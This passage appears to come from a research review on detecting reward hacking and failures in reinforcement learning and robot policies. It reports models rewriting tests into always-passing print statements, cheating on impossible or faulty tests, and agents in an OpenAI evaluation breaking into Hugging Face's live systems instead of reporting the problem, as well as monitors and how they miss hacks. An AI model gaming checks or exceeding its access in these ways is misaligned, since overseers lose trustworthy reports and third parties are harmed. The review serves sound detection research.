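where b is 1 if the answer has a chosen irrelevant feature and 0 otherwise. The feature was the use of particular words, a blessing, praise for the answer itself, or a particular format. The judge's score without the bonus serves as the clean reward. The average gap between the two rewards is therefore half the share of answers with the feature.

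The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with each of the four features on two sets of tasks, instruction following and medical questions. The model learned to exploit the flaw in six of the eight runs. They defined the start of hacking as the first step at which both the gap and the feature's share among high-scoring answers passed set thresholds. Because the thresholds are arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs and used the most common result.

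The table lists the six runs by onset. The odds ratio comes from the first 60 training steps. A value below 1 means the feature was less common in good answers than in bad ones. The last column gives the onset estimated by the best detector, an AI agent that read the training logs without access to the clean reward.

| Task | Planted preference | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | Detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
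| Medical questions | blessing | 68 | 1.02 | 75 |
| Medical questions | particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 86 |
| Instructions | particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 132 |
| Instructions | format | 301 | 0.86 | 383 |
| Medical questions | self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 454 |
| Instructions | self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 482 |

Features that accompanied good answers tended to become dominant sooner. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that training reinforces these features along with the good answers. If this pattern holds beyond the six runs, the flaws in the reward that a model finds first may also be the hardest to notice, because the proxy reward and the quality of the work rise together at that stage.

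The hacks hurt the model's performance. On a separate test of instruction following, it scored 31.7 before training and 33.3 after training without a planted flaw, but only 23.7 after it had learned to praise itself. On medical questions, the corresponding scores were 42.8, 47.4 and 36.1. The other planted preferences did less harm there, and those models still scored slightly higher than the model before training.

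CHERRL's gap is a clear warning sign, but it exists only because the researchers planted the flaw. Developers would have to estimate it by grading a sample of answers by another method. Suppose reviewers grade 100 answers, and their scores differ from the judge's by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. If one answer in five has the planted feature, the gap averages 0.1. That is nearly three times the standard error of about 0.036, so the gap is probably detectable.

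The second measure must not share the judge's preferences. On Arena-Hard, a general test in which a language model compares pairs of answers, the self-praising instruction model scored 10.5 and the model trained without a planted flaw scored 8.5. A developer who relied on that test would have concluded that the hacked model was better.

### Monitors that read single answers

An ordinary anomaly detector compares each output with normal outputs, which is a weak test for this kind of hacking. A fluent medical answer that ends with a blessing is suspicious only because blessings were rare early in training and later appeared in most high-scoring answers. If engineers keep refitting the detector on recent answers, it starts to classify the hack as normal.

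The CHERRL comparison supports this. Two monitors that judged each training step separately missed the hack in three of the six runs, and giving one of them the proxy score didn't help. The best detector compared early answers with late ones, formed a hypothesis about the shortcut, measured how common it was and narrowed down when it began. It found all six hacks with a total dating error of 120 steps, 82 of them in the format run, where the onset was hard to date. General-purpose coding agents also found all six but dated them less accurately, with total errors of 198 to 420 steps.

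These figures show how well a detector can date a hack afterwards, but not how soon it would raise an alarm during training, because the detector can use answers from after the onset. All six runs contained a hack, so the comparison doesn't measure false alarms.

Another approach is to change something that shouldn't affect the score and see whether the score changes. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) does this by changing, for example, an answer's formatting and checking that its content has stayed the same. If the score depends heavily on the formatting, the reward probably favors appearance. In a simulator, the same approach can expose a policy that depends on a bug in the physics.

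Shihab and colleagues first posted the paper in July 2025, and these results are from the January 2026 revision. On 2,156 expert-labelled episodes from 15 reinforcement learning environments, the method found 81.7% of the hacks, and 78.4% of its alarms were correct. On 1,200 labelled examples from language models, it found 78.6% of the hacks, and 74.2% of its alarms were correct. They also found warning signs before quality declined, so the method may provide some lead time.

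As with the surgical monitor, most alarms would be false if hacks were rare. If half of the 2,156 episodes had contained a hack, the method would have flagged about 22.5% of the honest ones. At the same rates, if 1% of episodes contained a hack, only 3.5% of the alarms would be correct. The method would then be more useful for choosing which episodes to review than for stopping a training run automatically.

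### Models that rewrite their tests

When a language model learns to write code, its reward usually comes from running tests on that code. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, deliberately gave two small models permission to change the tests, without suggesting that they do so. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test. Training went through three phases:

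1. In roughly the first ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but their versions contained checks that their own programs failed. The reward stayed low.
2. Until about step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success.
3. They then returned to rewriting the tests, replacing the checks with commands that only printed a message. These always passed, and the reward rose sharply.

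The pattern appeared with both models and in all five repetitions. Monitoring the reward would have revealed little before the third phase, although attempts to tamper were common from the start. A simple check for changes to the test file would have caught these attempts immediately. When tampering leaves such a trace, the reward is a late and indirect sign of it.

Wu and Tang also looked for a sign inside the models. They wrote pairs of ordinary sentences that differed only in whether someone took an illegitimate shortcut, and used 60 pairs to calculate the average difference d in the model's internal activations. For a new program, the score is

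s = h · d,

where h is the model's activation and the product measures how far it points in the direction of d. The score separated hacks from other attempts with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for directions that represented wordiness, formality and code style. If this figure combines early and late training steps, it could have the same bias as the before-and-after comparisons of anomaly detectors, since most successful hacks came late. But the score stayed stable in training runs without access to the tests, which makes that explanation less likely.

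Wu and Tang then used the score to reduce the reward for suspected hacks. This suppressed hacking in their experiments, but it also makes the score part of what the model is trained to optimise. A model might eventually learn hacks that the score doesn't detect, so developers would still need a separate check.

Reward hacking on one task can also be a warning sign of misconduct elsewhere. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that reward hacking learned in training generalised to other misconduct. Wu and Tang cite this study among the evidence that models can progress from gaming a score to deception that persists after training. An anomaly in the reward for a coding task may therefore matter even if nobody intends to use the model for that task.

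### Tests that are wrong or impossible to pass

For code, the obvious independent measure is a set of tests that the model never sees. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared such hidden tests with a check for edited test files and with a language model that reads the code. That language model was very good at recognising clear cases of hacking, and the hidden tests added little. One likely reason is that programs with honest mistakes also fail hidden tests, so a failure doesn't prove that the model cheated.

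Tests that contradict the task avoid this ambiguity, because no honest solution can pass them. The 2025 benchmark ImpossibleBench uses such tests. Gomez (2026) reports in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* that leading models cheated on them up to 76% of the time, and that stronger models generally cheated more.

An impossible task resembles the safe states of Everitt and colleagues, since the evaluator knows in advance that an honest attempt earns nothing. Any reward for passing is an anomaly with almost no risk of a false alarm. If a model cheats at a rate of 76% and its attempts are independent, three such tasks would expose it with a probability of 1 − 0.24³, or about 99%. At a rate of 5%, the evaluator would need 45 tasks for a 90% chance of exposing it. The cheating rate on impossible tasks may overstate cheating in ordinary work, because cheating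 is the only way to earn the reward on an impossible task.

Some tests are wrong by accident. Gomez gave eight leading models nine programming problems from EvilGenie whose tests rejected valid solutions or contained incorrect data. The models hacked in 23.6% of 360 runs, by writing expected answers directly into the program or by editing the tests. On problems with sound tests, hacking was close to zero. The 23.6% rate isn't typical of all models, since Gomez excluded six that hacked in fewer than 8% of their runs. But the contrast between sound and faulty tests suggests that when hacks cluster on one task, developers should check the task as well as the model.

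Gomez then gave the models a written policy against hacking and a tool for reporting faulty tests. The policy alone reduced hacking to 9.7% and the tool alone to 15.0%. Together they reduced it to 5.3% without measurably reducing the number of problems solved. All the remaining hacks came from two Gemini models, and most of them involved editing the tests.

The reports also revealed faults in an additional 10.1% of runs, beyond those found by monitoring the models' reasoning and comments. They identified the real fault 99.4% of the time, compared with 85.8% for concerns found by monitoring. Unlike a reward monitor, a report can expose a misspecified reward before anyone exploits it.

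Gomez describes an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI in which agents met tasks that were impossible as configured. Instead of reporting the problem, the agents looked for ways around it and eventually broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a major AI platform. The 22% of tasks that no model had previously solved accounted for 93% of what the agents discussed on a channel they had improvised. OpenAI concluded that its monitors, which read the models' reasoning and not their rewards, would have flagged the activity more than a day before the break-in, but they weren't running on those evaluations.

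## Which anomalies come before unsafe behaviour

An alarm makes an agent safer only if harm would otherwise follow and something can still prevent it. Unsafe behaviour here means behaviour that ends in harm, such as a cart hitting a wall or a robot dropping its load. Haider and colleagues similarly define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk of harm, and risk as the probability of a harmful event multiplied by its severity.

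If unsafe behaviour is defined by its outcome, it is distinct from low reward and novelty, and we can ask whether either one predicts it. On the slippery floor, the cart gets a reward of 3 instead of 10 but damages nothing. On the new track, its readings are unfamiliar, but there is no wall to hit. According to *EqC* (2026), a robot may handle an unfamiliar scene without help, while runs in ordinary conditions often fail because an object slips, something blocks the view or small control errors add up.

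### The argument for transition anomalies

Transition anomalies arguably give better warning of unsafe behaviour than observation anomalies do. An unfamiliar scene may not change what any action does, and an agent does harm through the consequences of its actions. If those consequences change after training, the policy keeps choosing actions suited to the old ones. A transition detector measures this change, so it should raise an alarm before any harm occurs.

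An agent's actions can have harmful consequences even when the world responds to them normally. Suppose the cart's position sensor starts to read 3 m too low. The wheels and floor work normally, but the cart drives past the dock and hits the wall. On the slippery floor, the cart only arrives late, so the observation anomaly is the dangerous one of these two faults. As with fault C, a transition detector would catch it only at the step where it begins.

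The policy was also fitted to the observations it saw in training, and changing those can do as much damage. *ActFovea* (2026) reports that one robot policy succeeded in 93.0% of undisturbed runs. Its success rate fell to 83.1% when the arm's movements drifted from its commands, 76.2% when the images arrived late, and 49.3% when a persistent overlay was added to the camera image.

Other tests changed only what the robot saw, what it was told or where it started. In *LIBERO-Plus*, the model OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 93.3% of runs with a new background, 56.4% with a moved camera and 31.9% when the arm started in a different pose. *RoboSeed* (2026) found a similar pattern in a newer model, which succeeded in about 97% of standard runs, about 94% with new backgrounds, 66% with a moved camera and 61% with a new starting pose. *RoboSeed* cautions that the categories differ in difficulty, so the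 figures don't show which kind of change is worse in general. The figures also measure only whether the robot finished the task, not whether it caused harm.

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a broader benchmark, leaves the same question open. It has more than 60 tasks in which researchers can disturb the agent's observations, the rewards it sees, its actions or the dynamics. Two standard algorithms controlling a simulated running robot lost reward quickly as noise in the readings or the actions increased, especially when they had trained without noise. An algorithm designed for changing dynamics also did much worse when gravity and wind varied, or when the robot's body changed shape.

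These results can't be used to rank the kinds of anomaly, because the tests didn't match the disturbances for severity, and the agents in the dynamics tests had trained under the changes. The way a disturbance is chosen also affects performance, as reward fell further when a language model picked the false readings for a simulated four-legged robot than when they came from random noise in the same range. Gu and colleagues mostly measured reward, but they also tested two algorithms designed to limit a safety cost on a walking robot. With noise in the actions or in the observed cost, one algorithm got worse quickly and the other did better than it had without noise.

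The argument also assumes that the agent first meets the changed dynamics somewhere harmless. This is true if the whole floor is slippery, because the first command reveals it 10 m from the dock. But if only the floor at the dock is icy, all ten advances look normal, and the first surprising transition occurs when the cart tries to stop and slides 2 m into the wall.

### A robot arm that drops its load

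The most direct evidence comes from the robot arm that Haider and colleagues tested in 2024. The arm had to pick up a box and carry it to a target. They froze its policy and recorded 100 runs in normal conditions and 100 under each of five changes:

- The box started near the edges of the table.
- The box was 20 times heavier.
- A sphere replaced the box.
- The box was twice as large in each dimension.
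- The box moved by itself at 0.25 m/s.

A drop counted as dangerous if the object fell to the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 cm. The reward was −1 for every step the object was not at its target. The last column gives the number of dangerous drops that the arm could have avoided by stopping early enough.

| Condition | Average reward | Failed runs | Runs with a dangerous drop | Preventable |
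|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | −7.0 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Unfamiliar position | −20.2 | 11 | 12 | 11 |
| Heavy box | −19.4 | 18 | 30 | 30 |
| Sphere | −34.0 | 44 | 36 | 32 |
| Big box | −48.5 | 86 | 52 | 51 |
| Moving box | −47.0 | 56 | 68 | 27 |

Reward and task success predicted harm poorly. The unfamiliar position and the heavy box reduced the average reward by about the same amount, but the heavy box led to two and a half times as many drops. With the moving box, 68 runs had a dangerous drop and 56 failed, so in at least 12 runs the arm dropped the box and still completed the task.

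In the table, the arm dropped the heavy box, a transition anomaly, more often than a normal box in an unfamiliar place. This fits the argument for transition anomalies, but the difference could also come from severity, which Haider and colleagues did not match across the changes. The unfamiliar position is also the only condition that is purely an observation anomaly. The moving box, for example, breaks the normal dynamics and soon reaches unfamiliar positions too. The big box changes what happens when the gripper closes, but its centre probably also sits at an unusual height from the start.

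To find the preventable drops, they replayed each dangerous run exactly and stopped the arm one step before the drop, then two steps before, and so on, until stopping avoided the drop. An alarm was timely only if it came before this last chance to prevent the drop, which was on average 10 steps before the drop for the unfamiliar position and 19 for the heavy box.

A nearest-neighbour detector, which scores single observations, was compared with PEDM, which scores transitions. Each detector's threshold was set so that 1% of normal steps scored above it.

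| Condition | AUROC, neighbour | AUROC, PEDM | Timely, neighbour | Timely, PEDM | False alarms, neighbour | False alarms, PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar position | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Heavy box | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Sphere | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Big box | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Moving box | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

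The AUROC measures how well a detector recognises the disturbance, and it averaged 0.90 for both. The other columns measure warnings of harm. The rates match whole numbers of runs if the timely rate is a share of all runs with a dangerous drop and the false-alarm rate is a share of disturbed runs without one. On this reading, PEDM gave timely warnings of 13 of the 30 heavy-box drops, while the nearest-neighbour detector gave only 3. For the moving box, PEDM's 20 timely warnings covered most of the 27 preventable drops, and its timely rate is low partly because it also counts drops that were not preventable.

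The heavy box therefore partly supports the argument. The transition detector did much better, but it still missed 17 drops that stopping could have prevented. The extra weight probably has little effect on the readings until the gripper starts to lift the box, which leaves little time for a warning.

False alarms were the larger problem. A third detector, which forecasts several steps with a recurrent network, did no better, and the average false-alarm rates of the three ranged from 0.81 to 0.85. Many of these alarms detected a real but harmless disturbance. Others were probably normal steps that happened to exceed the threshold. If 1% of normal steps exceed it and the steps are independent, about 39% of normal 50-step runs would contain an alarm. The nearest-neighbour detector's rate on harmless heavy-box runs was close to this, at 0.40, so that detector may not have responded to the extra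 weight at all.

A rule that stops every disturbed run immediately would have a false-alarm rate of 1.00 and a timely rate equal to the share of drops that were preventable. For the unfamiliar position, that share is 11/12, or 0.92. The nearest-neighbour detector had the same timely rate and a false-alarm rate of 0.86, so it was only slightly better than stopping every run. PEDM missed two more drops but raised far fewer false alarms. In the other four conditions, neither detector's timely rate was noticeably higher than its false-alarm rate. Once the arm was in a disturbed environment, the alarms were of little use for predicting whether it was about to drop something.

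Haider and colleagues conclude that such detectors are sensitive but not specific. Monitors that learn from examples of failure may have the same problem, because they may learn to recognise a particular disturbance rather than imminent danger. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) therefore tests its monitor on visual changes that were not in the data used to fit it.

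### Requiring two warning signs

One way to reduce false alarms is to require a second sign of trouble. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, describe FIPER, a monitor that raises an alarm only if the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's actions are uncertain. The policies they tested had learned from human demonstrations, and they plan a short sequence of actions at a time. FIPER works as follows:

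1. FIPER scores how unfamiliar each observation is by the error in predicting a random network's output, as Burda and colleagues do. It trains the predictor on successful runs and, to focus on what matters for the task, gives both networks the policy's internal features instead of the raw image.
2. The policy generates many action sequences from the same observation, and FIPER measures their entropy.
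3. FIPER adds up each score over a window of recent steps and raises an alarm when both sums exceed their thresholds.

FIPER uses entropy instead of variance because a competent robot may have several good options. Suppose half the sampled actions steer left around an obstacle and half steer right. The variance is large, but if it sorts the actions into ten intervals, they fill only two, so the entropy is ln 2, or 0.69. If the actions were spread evenly over all ten intervals, the entropy would be ln 10, or 2.30.

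Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones (folding a rope and pushing a chair). They changed some of the objects and starting positions, and the policies could handle some of these changes. With thresholds that varied during the run, FIPER caught 91% of failures and raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs. When either sign alone could raise an alarm, FIPER caught nearly all failures but raised false alarms in 95% of successful runs.

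Waiting for both signs delays the alarm. In failed runs, the first alarm came on average 30% of the way through the maximum run length, compared with 2% when either sign was enough. Römer and colleagues suggest accepting either sign if a failure could endanger people or damage expensive equipment.

These results concern task failure. They show that unfamiliar observations are a more specific warning when the policy is also uncertain. Neither of FIPER's signs is a transition score, so the results don't show whether changed dynamics would give a better warning.

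### Alarms that only measure time

A monitor can also appear to predict failure when it only measures how long a run has lasted. In many robot tests, a run ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failed run continues to a fixed limit. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, tested how well a clock could predict failure without any sensors. They calibrated it the same way as a real monitor, using successful runs to set when it would raise an alarm.

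Suppose 90% of successful runs end within 20 steps, and every failed run lasts 38. A clock that sounds at step 21 flags every failure and 10% of the successes, so its balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95. In general, the best that any clock can achieve is

½ (1 + D),

where D is the largest amount by which the share of successful runs that have ended exceeds the share of failed runs that have ended, at any one step.

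Li and colleagues compared the clock with FIPER on FIPER's own five tasks. The table gives balanced accuracy, for which guessing scores 0.5. The last column includes only runs that were still going at a quarter of the maximum length, and counts only alarms before that point. A clock scores exactly 0.5 in that column because it gives the same result for all these runs.

| Task | Clock | FIPER | FIPER, first quarter |
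|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Folding a rope | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Pushing a chair | 1.00 | 0.97 | too few runs |

The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of the five tasks. High accuracy on these tasks is therefore weak evidence of foresight, though this doesn't show that FIPER itself works like a clock. Detection benchmarks that compare early steps with late ones have a similar bias. FIPER's scores in the first quarter measure early warning better, and they are modest. FIPER did better on a measure that gives more credit for early alarms, on which the clock was never significantly ahead.

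In a controlled test, Li and colleagues ran 816 new episodes with the robot policy GR00T N1.7. Changing only the rule for ending an episode raised the clock's balanced accuracy from 0.500 to 0.965.

They also ran the closest thing to a direct test of the argument for transition anomalies. They trained five networks to predict how a simulated robot's joints and gripper would move, given its state and action. They then tried to predict task failure from the type of task, the elapsed time and the robot's motion, with and without the surprise over the last ten transitions. Adding surprise raised the AUROC by only 0.010, less than the 0.02 they had set in advance as the minimum useful gain. In a secondary test, adding a score for how unfamiliar the images were raised it by 0.026.

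The uncertainty ranges of the two gains overlap, so the result doesn't show that unfamiliar images are the better warning, but it doesn't support the claim that transition surprise is better either. The test may be unfair to transition detectors, because the networks predicted only the robot's own movement and could miss an object slipping out of the gripper.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

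The argument for transition anomalies fails most clearly when an agent competently pursues the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this behaviour in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

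This is goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in the new setting but earns little reward, because it behaves as if it were maximising a different reward. In training, running to the end and collecting the coin had always produced the same result, so the reward did not favour either goal.

Jumps, falls and enemies work as they did in training, so a transition detector would find almost nothing unusual. The anomaly is in the observation: a familiar coin appears in an unfamiliar place. A detector that scores whole images might miss such a small change, and FIPER's second sign would probably be absent too, because the agent doesn't hesitate. The reward function is also unchanged, so a reward monitor would detect only that the coin's reward never arrived, and only if the agent still received rewards after training. An agent that learned to hack its reward could be similarly hard to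 detect if it later misbehaved in a familiar environment.

Ordinary test scores can make the problem look like partial success. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected a randomly placed coin in 59.1% of levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.5%, since an agent that runs through a level often hits the coin by accident. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was good at avoiding monsters and lava.

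Langosco and colleagues found other examples, including one in a game where the agent earned rewards for opening chests and needed a key for each. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where it made sense to collect every key. In mazes that differed only in having twice as many keys as chests, it still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

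Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins throughout the right-hand fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. In both cases, the designers knew which feature to vary, but they may not know this for a more complicated task.

Langosco and colleagues argue that a competent agent with the wrong goal may be more dangerous than an incompetent one, because it can use its skills to reach very bad outcomes. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, gives nearly the opposite order of urgency for robots. Agia's monitor, Sentinel, checks for erratic behaviour by comparing the actions that a policy plans at successive moments. This alarm must be fast, because a robot that keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right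 might hit it. Agia considers a lack of progress less urgent, such as when the robot confidently puts an object in the wrong place. A separate vision-language model checks video of the robot for these failures.

How urgent a failure is depends on which wrong goal the agent is pursuing. It is more urgent to stop an agent that is confidently pushing a trolley towards a person than one that is putting a cup on the wrong shelf. Agia reports that Sentinel detected over 97% of failures, but this result should also be compared with what a clock alone achieves. When Li and colleagues applied Sentinel's alarm rule to elapsed time, the balanced accuracy was between 0.89 and 1.00.

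### The response to an alarm

An alarm's value depends on the fallback policy that takes over. As Mittag and colleagues point out, an alarm can help a system stop or switch to another controller, but it can't guarantee safety by itself. In Haider and colleagues' experiment, the fallback was to stop moving. This could have prevented all 30 of the heavy-box drops but only 27 of the 68 moving-box drops, probably because the box kept moving after the arm had stopped. These counts apply only to that fallback, and one that held or blocked the box might have prevented more drops.

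Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, tested this by restoring a simulated robot to saved points in its runs and trying different responses. They studied 66 failures of OpenVLA-OFT on *LIBERO-Plus* tasks. They counted a saved point as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the robot's chance of success from there was at least 50%.

Of the 66 failed runs, 14 contained a recoverable point if the policy carried on, and 33 did if the robot paused, lowered and released any object it was holding, and backed away before the policy resumed. Allowing either response raised the number to 34, leaving 32 runs with no recoverable point. For a deliberately weakened version of the policy, the same recovery routine reduced the number of recoverable failures from 50 to 43 out of 51.

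Alarms often came too late. With the recovery routine, the median last recoverable point was step 64 of 220. A monitor that counted the steps since the gripper's last noticeable movement raised its alarms at step 133 on average in failed runs. *PREFAIL* (2026) provides a way to measure this problem when a robot carries objects that only friction holds in place. Its dataset marks the latest moment at which intervention can still prevent a failure.

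False alarms have a cost as well. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated when it is worth stopping a run and starting again. They measured costs in resets and priced time so that a typical successful run cost 0.1 of a reset. In the OpenVLA-OFT tests, about 14% of runs failed, or 0.159 failures for every success. Stopping a failed run at its first step would save 220 steps, worth about 0.23 of a reset. Stopping a successful run by mistake would cost about 1.24 resets, including the replacement attempt. A perfectly prompt detector would therefore break even at a false-alarm rate of

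0.159 × 0.23 / 1.24 ≈ 0.03, or 3%.

The progress monitor was slower and missed some failures, so its break-even false-alarm rate was only 1.0%, while its actual rate was 7.25%. None of the monitors tested on the two main policies was clearly better than never intervening, although most had passed the usual tests of accuracy and timing. Using the recovery routine instead of a reset reduced the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13.

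This calculation doesn't apply directly to dangerous failures, because the robots in these tests failed only by running out of time. Suppose each failure also caused damage as bad as two resets, and a prompt alarm always prevented that damage. A false alarm would then be as bad as about 1.56 resets, because the replacement attempt might fail too. The break-even rate would be 0.159 × 2.23 / 1.56, or about 23%. So an alarm that is too unreliable to save time can still be worth having if it prevents harm.

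More elaborate fallbacks can suit the response to the situation. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes systems that use large language models to select a fallback, or to plan a new one that avoids known failures. It also describes a controller that repeatedly calculates which states the system could soon reach, and hands over to a safety controller if any of them is unsafe. This controller responds to predicted danger instead of novelty, so it needn't stop for every harmless anomaly. However, its predictions depend on a model of the dynamics, and a transition anomaly could make that model wrong.
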